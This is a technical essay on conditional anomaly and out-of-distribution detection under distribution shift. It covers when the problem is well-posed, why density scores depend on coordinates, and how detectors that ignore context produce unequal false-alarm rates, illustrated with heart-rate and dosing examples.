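# Conditional out-of-distribution detection under distribution shift: when it is well-posed and when models that ignore context fail

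## What makes an observation anomalous in its context?

Conditional anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that are unusual for the circumstances in which they occur. The usual example is a fast heart rate. The same reading can be expected during exercise but may mean a medical emergency at rest. Hospitals face this problem with patient records, banks with card payments, and factories with machines whose sound depends on load and speed.

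In this example, the heart rate is the observation (x), the variable being checked for anomalies. The activity is the context (c). It affects which heart rates are normal, but exercising or resting is not a symptom in itself. A conditional detector compares x with normal behaviour in context c. A context-independent model compares x with normal data pooled from all contexts, so it must classify a fast heart rate the same way whether the person is running or asleep.

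### Anomalies, outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

The survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines anomalies as patterns that depart from "a well defined notion of normal behavior". Faults and frauds are rare and take many forms, so many systems learn from normal data alone and flag whatever does not fit.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection developed separately from anomaly detection, in work on image and text classifiers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. The concern was that a classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, often with high confidence, so a food classifier will label a selfie as a dish. An OOD detector should reject inputs from a distribution other than the training distribution. In practice these are mostly inputs from new classes, and the system must still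 classify inputs from the known classes accurately. Anomaly detection doesn't require this classification and treats the normal data as one group, however many classes they contain.

Some authors treat anomaly, outlier, novelty and OOD as synonyms. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes anomalies, outliers and novelties with an example in which the normal data are horses. A zebra is an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution. A Falabella, a very small breed of horse, is an outlier, because it comes from the normal distribution but is improbable under it. A new breed that appears later is a novelty.

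Error rates are meaningful only if we distinguish anomalies, such as the zebra, from improbable but normal observations, such as the Falabella. This requires defining an anomaly as something that the normal process did not produce. If "anomalous" meant "improbable", a detector that flagged improbable observations could never raise a false alarm. Low probability is evidence of an anomaly, but it is sometimes misleading, as with the Falabella.

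Both ideas carry over to contexts if the reference distribution depends on the context. For contextual anomalies, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) replaces the single density of normal data with one that depends on a contextual variable. An observation is anomalous, or out of distribution, in its context if it did not come from the distribution of normal data for that context. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, point out that detecting unknown classes also fits this scheme, with the class label as the context.

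### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce an anomaly score, a number that is larger when the observation looks less normal. Given a density p for normal data, a natural choice is −log p, which grows as the density falls. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. An analyst can instead rank the observations by score and review them from the highest down, as Chandola and colleagues describe.

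The false-alarm rate is the probability that a normal observation scores above the threshold, and the power is the probability that an anomalous one does. Lowering the threshold never lowers either. The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on the number of records. Chandola and colleagues warn that in network security, where records run into the millions, a rate of a few per cent can overwhelm an analyst. With a million normal records a day, a rate of one per cent means ten thousand false alarms daily.

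To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot power against false-alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal observation, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. Yang and colleagues treat normal observations as positives and use a confidence score that is lower for anomalies, which gives the same AUROC because the two reversals cancel.

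A detector with a high AUROC can still have a bad threshold. If every score rises by the same amount after deployment, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold produces more alarms.

A detector's false-alarm rate can be low overall but high in some contexts. For example, a heart monitor might raise false alarms on one per cent of normal readings overall, but nearly all the false alarms might occur during exercise. Conditional validity is the stricter requirement that the false-alarm rate stay at or below the chosen level within each context. Thresholds can come from conformal p-values, which are computed by ranking a new score among the scores of held-out normal data. These p-values bound the false-alarm rate if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

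### Three densities, three questions

Suppose that the normal data come with a record of the context. Three densities describe them, and each belongs to a different question:

- The marginal density p(x): is this heart rate unusual over the person's life as a whole?
- The joint density p(x, c): is it unusual to find this heart rate together with this activity?
- The conditional density p(x | c): is this heart rate unusual for this activity?

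Two identities connect them. Write p(c) for the frequency of each context:

p(x, c) = p(x | c) p(c)

p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc

When there are only a few contexts, such as rest and exercise, the integral is a sum. The marginal density is therefore an average of the conditional densities, weighted by how common each context is.

The three can disagree about a single reading. In the invented cases below, "unusual" means a density low enough to raise an alarm.

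| Reading | Marginal | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate during exercise, in someone who seldom exercises | unusual | unusual | normal |
| Fast heart rate at rest, in someone who exercises a great deal | normal | unusual | unusual |
| Ordinary resting heart rate on a long flight, in someone who almost never flies | normal | unusual | normal |

The joint density may look like a safe compromise, since it does at least include the context. But taking logarithms of the first identity gives

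−log p(x, c) = −log p(x | c) − log p(c),

and the last term has nothing to do with the heart rate. It is a surcharge for being in a rare context, and it is why the joint density flags the passenger in the third row.

Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, show the effect with girls' heights simulated from World Health Organization growth curves. Their training data contained many more young girls than older ones. Detectors that learned the joint distribution of height and age, such as isolation forests (which look for points that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest), missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age. They also flagged girls whose height was normal for their age but whose age was rare in the data. An isolation forest does not compute a density, so the identity above does not strictly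 apply to it, but the second error has the same form as the surcharge.

*Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection* gives a similar example of a person who is far from everyone else in a plot of height against weight, but whose weight fits their height. Methods based on distance or density flag this person, whereas a method that models the relation between the two variables does not. Which result is right depends on whether the goal is to find rare body sizes or weights that are unusual for a given height.

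Conversely, a common value can be anomalous in its context. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, imagines a drug whose usual dose rises with age, and a young patient who receives a dose that is common only among older patients. Valko wanted to catch errors in hospital care, and objected that a search over all attributes at once would find unusual patients, such as those with a rare disease, rather than unusual decisions about patients. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, found that most outlier detection methods still worked in this joint space of all attributes.

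The joint density treats x and c alike, so writing p(x | c) requires first deciding which variables are being judged and which are the context. Chandola and colleagues stress that this decision is part of the problem statement. A single data set can support several choices. In their account of credit card fraud, one approach compares a purchase with the card owner's own history, and another compares it with other purchases at the same location. The context is the owner in the first approach and the location in the second, so the same payment could be normal under one and anomalous under the other.

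### What can change between training and deployment

A detector is trained on data from one period and is then used on data from another. Since p(x, c) is the product of p(x | c) and p(c), the distribution of normal data can change through either factor or both. Contexts that have no examples in the training data can also appear.

In a **context shift**, p(c) changes and p(x | c) stays the same. For example, someone might take up running after they start wearing a heart monitor. The distributions of their heart rate at rest and during exercise stay the same, but they spend more of their time exercising. Because the marginal density p(x) weights each p(x | c) by p(c), it shifts towards faster heart rates.

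A **behaviour shift** is a change in p(x | c). Suppose a doctor prescribes the runner a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. The runner's normal heart rate falls for every activity, while their habits stay the same. Chandola and colleagues list evolving normal behaviour among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection. Such a change can be harmless, or it can be the fault the detector is meant to catch. For example, wear alters a machine's sound at every speed, and only someone who knows the machine can tell how much of that change is ordinary ageing.

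Another problem arises when **a context is missing from the training data**. Bindini and colleagues study the diameter of the aorta, the body's main artery, in patients at possible cardiac risk. The normal diameter depends on age, sex, height and weight, but overweight children may be missing from the data altogether, because of ethical and practical obstacles or because imaging studies exclude them. We then cannot estimate p(x | c) directly for such a child and must extrapolate from other children. This cannot happen under overlap, the condition that every context that occurs in deployment was also possible in the training data. Conditioning on c does not remove the need for overlap. Wilkinghoff and colleagues warn that any model, conditional or not, will mistake a change of context for an anomaly if it has not been exposed to varied contexts.

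The OOD literature classifies shifts differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels given the input unchanged, and semantic shift as the appearance of new classes. A context shift is a covariate shift if the context is treated as the input and the observation as the label. In image detection, however, the input is usually the image, which is the observation. A covariate shift can then be either a context shift or a behaviour shift. If the context is the time of day, a larger share of night scenes is a context shift, while a new camera that alters the pictures at every hour is a behaviour shift.

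### How the idea developed

The practice predates its name, and Bindini and colleagues trace it to medical reference intervals and growth charts, citing work from 1972 onwards. In the classic version, a statistician fits a regression that predicts a measurement such as height from age and sex, subtracts the prediction from the actual value, and divides by the standard deviation of the errors. The result is a Z-score, and a typical rule flags cases where it exceeds 2. Bindini and colleagues remark that this medical literature does not intersect with the more recent work in machine learning.

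That work begins with *Conditional Anomaly Detection* by Song, Wu and colleagues (2007). People stop using detection software that keeps returning unremarkable records, so Song, Wu and colleagues relied on the user's knowledge to separate out "environmental attributes", now called the context. No user would take these attributes as a direct sign of an anomaly, but they affect the expected distribution of the other attributes. The method modelled the context and the observation each as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and learned how the first maps onto the second. They proposed three algorithms for fitting the model and compared them with standard detectors on more than 13 data sets. Bindini and colleagues object that the method may still exaggerate how anomalous a case is when its context is unusual, as the joint density does.

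Two years later, Chandola and colleagues included the idea in a general classification of anomalies and called it a "contextual anomaly". A point anomaly is unusual compared with all the data, while a contextual anomaly is unusual in one context but would be normal in another. Examples are a temperature of 35°F in summer at a place where it is normal in winter, or $1,000 of shopping in one week of July by someone who spends that much only at Christmas. A collective anomaly is a group of records that are abnormal together, such as a stretch of an electrocardiogram that stays too long at a value that is normal by itself.

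Research on OOD detection has largely set aside contextual anomalies. Yang and colleagues combined five related tasks in one framework but excluded contextual anomalies, partly because point anomalies are more popular in applications. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) starts from the same five tasks.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that anomaly detection should condition on context. They close with two "grand challenges", the first of which is to develop a theory of conditional abnormality that establishes when the conditional problem is well-posed and when a context-independent model is insufficient. There is no accepted theory of this kind yet, and the partial results are scattered across anomaly detection, conformal inference, hypothesis testing and learning theory.

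## When is conditional detection well-posed?

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard described a well-posed problem as "possible and determined". In the modern definition, given by Latz (2019) in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data, so that a small error in the data causes only a small error in the solution.

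In conditional detection, the data are normal observations with their contexts, and the solution is a verdict on each new observation. The table lists six conditions for a definite verdict, each with the requirement that fails without it. The conditions come from separate parts of probability and statistics, and their grouping here is a synthesis rather than a published theorem. The numerical examples that follow are invented unless a source is named.

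| Condition | Demand | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst decides in advance which variables are x and which are c | uniqueness | One record gets two verdicts |
| The detector has c when it must decide | existence | No rule based on x alone is right in every context |
| The training data determine normal behaviour in every deployment context | uniqueness | Several answers fit the same data |
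| The analyst states which observations are more extreme, or which anomalies to look for | uniqueness | A change of units changes the verdict |
| Normal behaviour in each context stays the same, or drifts by a bounded amount | stability | The false-alarm rate leaves its chosen level |
| Normal behaviour varies smoothly with the context | stability | No amount of data is enough |

### Having the context at hand

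Suppose a person's heart always beats slowly at rest and fast during exercise, and they spend half their time doing each. Even with a perfect model of p(x | c), a detector cannot determine whether a fast reading is abnormal unless it also receives the activity.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues consider scoring the observation under every possible context and keeping the lowest or the highest score. The lowest score hides anomalies. For example, a fast reading at rest gets a low score because it would be normal during exercise. The highest score exaggerates anomalies, and here it raises an alarm on every reading because each one is abnormal for one of the two activities.

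The training data must also include the context. A second person's heart might be slow half the time and fast half the time during both activities. Over a whole day, the two people would have the same distribution of heart rates, but a fast reading at rest would be impossible for the first and ordinary for the second. Wilkinghoff and colleagues note that, in general, many different sets of conditional distributions average to the same p(x). If nobody recorded the context, a detector may be able to infer it from other signals, but its output then depends on that inference.

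When the context is recorded, conditional detection is rarely ill-posed for mathematical reasons. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, explain that the conditional density p(x | c) exists whenever x and c have a joint density. Without a joint density, there is still a conditional distribution, but it may have no density. Suppose that a backup sensor always repeats the main sensor's reading. If the main sensor reads c, any backup reading x other than c is an anomaly, even though the score −log p(x | c) is undefined.

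### Deciding what to judge

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 5,000 have high blood pressure. Ten patients take a certain drug, and all ten have high blood pressure. If the drug is the context, the diagnosis of each of these ten is expected, with a conditional probability of 1. If the diagnosis is the context, the prescription is very unusual, with a conditional probability of 10/5,000, or 0.002. Both figures are correct. The choice between them depends on whether the hospital wants to check its diagnoses or its prescriptions, which can't be determined from the data.

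Wilkinghoff and colleagues define the problem so that any subset of the sensors can be tested using the rest as context. Three sensors allow six such splits. An analyst who tries all six, each with a false-alarm rate of one per cent, and reports the most alarming result may falsely flag up to six per cent of normal records. The analyst therefore has to choose the split before looking at the records.

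### Overlap

Even unlimited training data determine p(x | c) only up to a set of contexts with probability zero. Yan and colleagues show this with a random waiting time that depends on an unknown rate. They replace the rate's conditional distribution, given a wait of exactly 42, with an arbitrary one. The new version is as valid as the old one because a continuous waiting time equals 42 with probability zero. They consider the ambiguity harmless because the two versions differ only at a wait of exactly 42, which nobody will ever observe.

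This holds only if future contexts follow the same distribution as past ones. Suppose a factory tests a machine at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 100 revolutions per minute, then runs it at exactly 50 all day. That speed had probability zero during the tests and has probability one in production.

Overlap must therefore be defined more exactly, as the condition that any set of contexts with probability zero in training also has probability zero in deployment. Under this condition, any two valid versions of p(x | c) agree for all deployment contexts except a set with probability zero. Without it, deployment includes some contexts in which p(x | c) could be anything without changing the training distribution, so the false-alarm rate in those contexts could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

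The factory's case is less serious than this suggests, because it has plenty of recordings at nearby speeds such as 49.9 and 50.1. To use them, an engineer must assume that the normal sound changes continuously with speed. At most one version of p(x | c) is continuous over the whole tested range, so this assumption determines p(x | c) at 50. It does not determine p(x | c) at 200, which is far outside that range. Similarly, if a person's training data contain no exercise, their resting data would look the same whether or not a heart rate of 170 was normal for them on a run.

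### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Probability zero causes a different problem if the context is an isolated event instead of the value of a variable. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, begin with two independent variables X₁ and X₂, each with the standard normal distribution N(0,1), and ask for the distribution of X₁ given that X₁ = X₂. The usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, which here is zero. A natural way round this is to take pairs that almost agree and let the tolerance shrink. But there are at least two ways to do so:

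- If the difference X₁ − X₂ approaches 0, the density of X₁ approaches exp(−x²)/√π, which is highest at x = 0.
- If the ratio X₁/X₂ approaches 1, the density approaches |x| exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0.

The two limits differ because the tolerances define regions of different shapes around the line X₁ = X₂. A difference of at most ε gives a strip of constant width, while a ratio within ε of 1 gives a wedge that narrows to a point at the origin and so excludes most pairs near zero.

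Now suppose X₁ and X₂ are the readings of two sensors and the context is "the sensors agree". A first reading of 0 is the most normal value if agreement means that the difference between the readings is small, but the least normal if it means that their ratio is close to 1.

In the classic form of the paradox, an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the Earth's surface, and someone then learns which meridian it lies on. The probability that it is within 30° of the equator is 1/3 if the meridian is the limit of strips of constant width, but 1/2 if it is the limit of wedges between lines of longitude, which are widest at the equator.

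According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov answered the paradox by requiring the condition to belong to a stated partition, such as the set of all possible values of the difference. Borel also required a realistic account of the measurement, with events of positive probability. Yan and colleagues follow Kolmogorov: they condition on a variable and then insert its observed value. The paradox therefore causes no problem when the context is a recorded variable such as speed or age. It recurs if someone defines a context by a coincidence, such as two sensors agreeing or the flow into a tank equalling the flow out.

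Researchers disagree about whether to use geometry to choose a conditional distribution when the conditioning event has probability zero. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, note that almost any probability distribution can serve as the conditional one in this case, and they use the geometry of the space to select one. Yan and colleagues object that an event should not need a position in Euclidean space to have a meaning in probability. Trésor and Lukashchuk treat the measure of distance as a modelling assumption that the analyst should state along with the rest of the model.

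A simulation by Trésor and Lukashchuk shows how this assumption affects error rates. They generated random orientations of an object and kept the trials in which an instrument measured one angle as close to a target value. They then used a noisy sensor to estimate a second angle, with 2,000 trials at each noise level. Nominal 90 per cent intervals reached 90 per cent coverage only when the analysis measured distance the same way the instrument did, although the choice made little difference when the sensor noise was small. A similar problem arises when a detector takes its reference data from "nearby" contexts, because the records within 5 revolutions per minute of a given speed are not the same set as those within 5 per cent of it.

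### Why a density does not define anomalies

Even if we know p(x | c) exactly, we still have to decide which observations are the most extreme. We usually choose those with the lowest density, but the ranking by density depends on the units.

Suppose a person's resting heart rate x is normally distributed with a mean of 60 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 10. A doctor could equally well record the time between beats in seconds, z = 60/x. The density of z is the density of x divided by |dz/dx|, or equivalently multiplied by x²/60.

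| Heart rate | Time between beats | Density per beat per minute | Density per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.43 s | 0.0079 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.75 s | 0.0054 | 0.58 |

The fast reading is more anomalous than the slow one on the first scale but less anomalous on the second, even though both scales carry the same information about the patient.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, the verdict on an object should not depend on how someone encodes it, provided that the encoding is continuous and invertible. They then prove that scoring by density violates this principle as badly as possible. Take a strictly positive density p on a convex region, and any continuous score s that stays above some positive constant. There is an invertible change of coordinates after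 which the density at each point equals s. In one dimension it is

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt.

The slope of f is p/s, so dividing p by this slope gives s. In higher dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh stretch only the last coordinate this way. Because the score s was arbitrary, a perfect density model can rank the observations in almost any order, depending on the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh also show that it does not help to require coordinates in which the data have a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can exchange the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

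Ordinary changes of variable can also make detectors fail, not just artificial constructions like these. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) tested this on two-dimensional data, with independent coordinates drawn from N(0,1) for the background and N(1,1) for the anomalies. An autoencoder, which flags points that it reconstructs badly, and a normalizing flow, which estimates the density, both found the anomalies reasonably well. Replacing each coordinate by its cumulative probability under the background, which makes the background density constant, caused both to fail. After another transformation, tanh(x + 2), both systematically rated the anomalies as more normal than the background. The effect was smaller but not negligible in simulated particle collisions. Linear changes, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, are harmless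 because they multiply every density by the same constant.

"Extreme" can also be defined by typicality instead of low density. Generative models sometimes give foreign data a higher likelihood than their own training data. In response, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether the likelihood is typical of normal data, so a likelihood can be too high as well as too low. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, nearly all observations lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre, so the centre is an anomaly by typicality even though the density is highest there. Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality, like density, depends on the coordinates.

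Discrete observations avoid the problem with densities, because renaming a category does not change its probability. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories is arbitrary. If a hospital splits one common diagnosis into fifty subtypes, every patient who had the common diagnosis now has a rare one.

### Coordinates that depend on the context

Le Lan and Dinh do not treat contexts, but their argument extends to them directly. The following steps are derived here from their result. For each context c, let z = f_c(x) be an invertible change of coordinates. Then

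p(z | c) = p(x | c) / |det ∂f_c(x)/∂x|.

Applying their construction separately in each context gives p(z | c) = s(x, c) for any suitable score s. Conditioning therefore keeps the original ambiguity and adds a new one, because even linear changes of scale, which preserve the order within each context, can now change the order between contexts.

Such changes are common in practice. Suppose x is a dose in milligrams and c is the patient's weight in kilograms. Many doctors would record the dose per kilogram, z = x/c. Since p(z | c) = c · p(x | c), this multiplies the density by 80 for an 80 kg adult and by 10 for a 10 kg child. A single threshold on the density will then tend to flag more children and fewer adults than before, although the doses are the same.

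A single density threshold can fail even in fixed units. Suppose that normal observations follow N(0,1) in a steady context and N(0,100²) in a variable one. The density in the variable context peaks at 1/(100√(2π)), or about 0.0040, while a point three standard deviations from the mean in the steady context has a density of about 0.0044. A threshold of 0.0042 would therefore flag every observation in the variable context but accept a three-sigma deviation in the steady one.

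Lowering the threshold reduces the overall false-alarm rate but leaves the rates in the two contexts unequal. If the contexts are equally common, a threshold of about 0.00027 gives an overall rate of one per cent, but the rate is about 2 per cent in the variable context and 0.01 per cent in the steady one. In the steady context, a deviation must exceed 3.8 standard deviations to raise an alarm.

### Tail probabilities within a context

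The remedy is to compare each score only with the scores of normal observations in the same context. Let S(x, c) be any anomaly score, and let X be a normal observation in context c. Define the tail probability

u(x, c) = P( S(X, c) ≥ S(x, c) | c ).

This is the probability that a normal observation in the same context would score at least as high. The detector raises an alarm if u ≤ α, so in each context it flags the highest scores, up to a total probability of α. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α in every context, which is called conditional validity, and it is exactly α if the score has a continuous distribution. In the example above, the centre of the variable context has u = 1 and the three-sigma point has u = 0.0027, so the three-sigma point now correctly ranks as more anomalous. A conformal p-value estimates u if the held-out data come from the same context.

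Any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves u unchanged, even if the transformation differs between contexts. Rescaling x by a factor that depends on c therefore has no effect, so doses in milligrams and in milligrams per kilogram give the same results. The joint density's penalty for rare contexts doesn't affect u either, because it is the same for every observation in a context.

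The choice of score is still arbitrary. In the resting heart rate example, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 10. If the score is the distance from the mean, a rate of 42 has u = 0.07 and a rate of 80 has u = 0.05. If the score is the heart rate, so that only fast rates count as extreme, the values are 0.96 and 0.02. If the score is the time between beats, they are 0.04 and 0.98. All three detectors have the same false-alarm rate, but they detect different illnesses. Kasieczka and colleagues similarly conclude that flagging a fixed fraction of the rarest events is more robust to a change of coordinates than using a fixed density threshold, but is still sensitive to it.

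To choose a score on principle, the analyst has to make an assumption about the anomalies. Given a density q(x | c) for anomalous observations, the ratio q(x | c)/p(x | c) is a score that does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in hypothesis testing, this score also gives the greatest power within a context at a given false-alarm rate. Le Lan and Dinh mention an older interpretation of density scoring as the special case in which q is uniform. Anyone who flags low densities is therefore assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the data happen to use. Le Lan and Dinh object only to leaving such assumptions unstated.

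### Drift

The tail probability depends on p(x | c), so it is reliable only if p(x | c) in deployment is close to what it was in training. In the example above, a detector for fast resting heart rates with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would set its threshold at 83 beats per minute. If the person becomes pregnant and their normal resting rate rises by 15 beats per minute, the false-alarm rate rises to about 20 per cent. A rise of one beat per minute would raise it only to 1.3 per cent.

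A bound on the drift also bounds the false-alarm rate. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, such as the detector raising an alarm. If p(x | c) moves by at most δ in this distance, a detector with a false-alarm rate of α in context c will therefore have a rate of at most α + δ after the change. For the rise of one beat per minute, δ is 0.04, so the bound is five per cent, which is far above the actual rate.

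Latz argues that the right distance between distributions depends on the application, and detection is an example. Suppose a sensor always reads 0 when a machine is idle, and any higher reading raises an alarm. If the sensor drifts and always reads 0.001 when the machine is idle, a distance based on how far the values shift is small, but the false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 1. The total variation distance is also 1, which correctly shows that the bound has become useless.

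### Smoothness

Estimating p(x | c) is straightforward if there are a few contexts with many records each. If the context is continuous, few records share the same value, so the estimate has to use records from neighbouring contexts. This works only if normal behaviour is similar in similar contexts.

Suppose instead that we divide the range of c into a million narrow cells and toss a coin in each to decide whether x, which lies between 0 and 1, has the density 1 + cos(πx) or 1 − cos(πx). The first density is highest at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. A thousand training records can fall in at most a thousand cells, or 0.1 per cent of the total. In any cell without a record, a value near 1 is equally likely to be the most normal value or the most abnormal one, and we cannot tell which from the data.

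Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness*, use a construction of this kind to prove that, for every sample size, the worst-case error of any estimator stays above a fixed positive constant, however smooth p(x | c) is as a function of x. This holds even if p(c) is known exactly. For any number of records, the cells can be made so narrow that almost certainly no two records share one.

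Li and colleagues restore the possibility of learning by assuming smoothness in the context:

∫ |p(x | c) − p(x | c′)| dx ≤ W ‖c − c′‖^γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here W limits how fast normal behaviour can change as the context changes. An exponent above 1 would force p(x | c) to be the same in every context. Their estimator groups records with similar contexts and estimates one density for each group. With n records, its average error shrinks in proportion to

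n^(−1/(d_x/β + d_c/γ + 2)),

where d_x and d_c are the numbers of observed and contextual variables, and β measures the smoothness in x. No estimator can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

Each extra context variable therefore increases the number of records needed to reduce the error. If β = γ = 1 and there is one observed variable, a single context variable gives a rate of n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many records. With ten context variables, the rate is n^(−1/13), and halving the error takes about 8,000 times as many.

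The error in this theorem is also an average over contexts, weighted by how common they are. The integral of the absolute difference between two densities can be as large as 2, so the average error can be as low as 0.02 even when the estimate is completely wrong in a context that makes up one per cent of cases.

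## When does a model that ignores context fail?

Even when p(x) and p(x | c) are known exactly, a model that ignores context and a conditional detector can differ in which observations they rank as most unusual and in how often they flag normal observations. Derivations and numbers below without a named source are original, and the numerical examples are invented.

### The difference between the scores

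The joint density p(x, c) equals both p(x | c) p(c) and p(c | x) p(x). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives

log p(x | c) − log p(x) = log p(c | x) − log p(c).

Either side is the pointwise mutual information of x and c. It is positive if seeing x makes the context c more probable, and negative if it makes c less probable. Rearranging shows how the two anomaly scores are related:

−log p(x) = −log p(x | c) + [log p(c | x) − log p(c)].

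The marginal score is therefore too high for observations that fit their context and too low for those that do not, which are the ones a detector should catch.

With a finite number of contexts, the marginal score can exceed the conditional score by at most −log p(c), because p(c | x) is at most 1. When p(c) = 0.1, this limit is about 2.3 using natural logarithms. The conditional score can exceed the marginal score by any amount, because p(c | x) can be arbitrarily close to zero.

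The average of the pointwise mutual information over normal data is the mutual information I(X; C). It is zero if x and c are independent and positive otherwise, so the two scores agree everywhere only under independence. Ignoring context can be unsafe even when I(X; C) is small, because the average covers only normal data, which contain hardly any mismatches between x and c. For example, if there are two contexts and one makes up 0.1 per cent of normal data, I(X; C) cannot exceed 0.008, however badly the marginal score performs in the rare context.

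### A resting heart rate of 130

Suppose a person spends 90 per cent of their time at rest, with heart rates distributed as N(70, 8²), and 10 per cent exercising, with heart rates distributed as N(140, 12²). The marginal densities at 130 and 90 beats per minute are

p(130) = 0.9 × (3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴) + 0.1 × 0.0235 = 0.00235

p(90) = 0.9 × 0.00219 + 0.1 × 0.000006 = 0.00197.

At rest, a rate of 130 is 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a rate of 90 is 2.5 above it. The pooled model still ranks 130 as more normal than 90, because nearly all of its density at 130 comes from exercise readings. The table gives the scores for several readings, using natural logarithms.

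| Reading | Conditional, −log p(x \| c) | Marginal, −log p(x) | Joint, −log p(x, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 at rest | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 90 at rest | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 130 at rest | 31.1 | 6.1 | 31.2 |
| 130 during exercise | 3.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 70 during exercise | 20.4 | 3.1 | 22.7 |

A heart rate of 70 during exercise might mean that the heart is failing to respond to effort, but it gets the same marginal score as the most typical resting reading. The pointwise mutual information between "130" and "rest" is −25, while the average pointwise mutual information over normal data is 0.32.

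*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) makes a similar argument with variances, observing that a conditional detector has to cope only with the variance within a context, which is typically much smaller than the total. The total variance is the average variance within contexts plus the variance of the context means, or 72 + 441 = 513 for the heart rates. A detector that used only the overall mean of 77 and standard deviation of 22.6 would place a rate of 110 just 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, whereas it is 5 standard deviations above the mean for someone at rest. However, the variance within a context is smaller than the total only on average. A context can have a larger variance than the pooled data, and conditioning then makes the detector more tolerant in that context.

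### Unequal false-alarm rates

Let r(c) be the probability that a normal observation in context c raises an alarm. The overall false-alarm rate is the average

R = Σ p(c) r(c),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous contexts. Calibration on pooled data controls R but not the individual rates. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, make the same point about conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible values for a variable. If we flag every value outside the set, a normal value that falls outside it is a false alarm.

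If R is at most α, then each term p(c) r(c) is also at most α, so

r(c) ≤ min(1, α / p(c)).

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses this step in a proof. At α = 5 per cent, a context with a share of 50 per cent can have a false-alarm rate of up to 10 per cent, and one with a share of 5 per cent can have a rate of 100 per cent. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients but never for those under 25. By the formula, this is possible only if at most 5 per cent of the patients are under 25.

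Ordinary density thresholds can come close to this worst case. In the heart-rate example, a threshold of 0.00223 on p(x) gives an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but it flags 1.4 per cent of normal readings at rest and 37 per cent of normal readings during exercise. It flags a resting rate of 90 but accepts a resting rate of 130. If the person exercised only 4 per cent of the time, a threshold with the same overall false-alarm rate would flag every reading taken during exercise.

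If a context shift changes the mix to p′(c) and the threshold stays fixed, each r(c) stays the same and the overall rate changes by

R′ − R = Σ [p′(c) − p(c)] r(c).

In the worst case, a context that makes up 5 per cent of observations and has a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent grows to half of all observations, which raises the overall false-alarm rate from 5 to at least 50 per cent. If the person in the example starts to exercise half the time, their overall false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 19 per cent, although their heart behaves as it did before. If an injury stops them exercising, the rate falls to 1.4 per cent, but the detector is no better at catching abnormal resting readings.

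If every r(c) is equal, the sum is zero and the mix does not matter. If every r(c) is at most α, the overall rate is at most α for any mix of the same contexts. Angelopoulos and colleagues achieve this for a finite set of groups by giving each group its own threshold.

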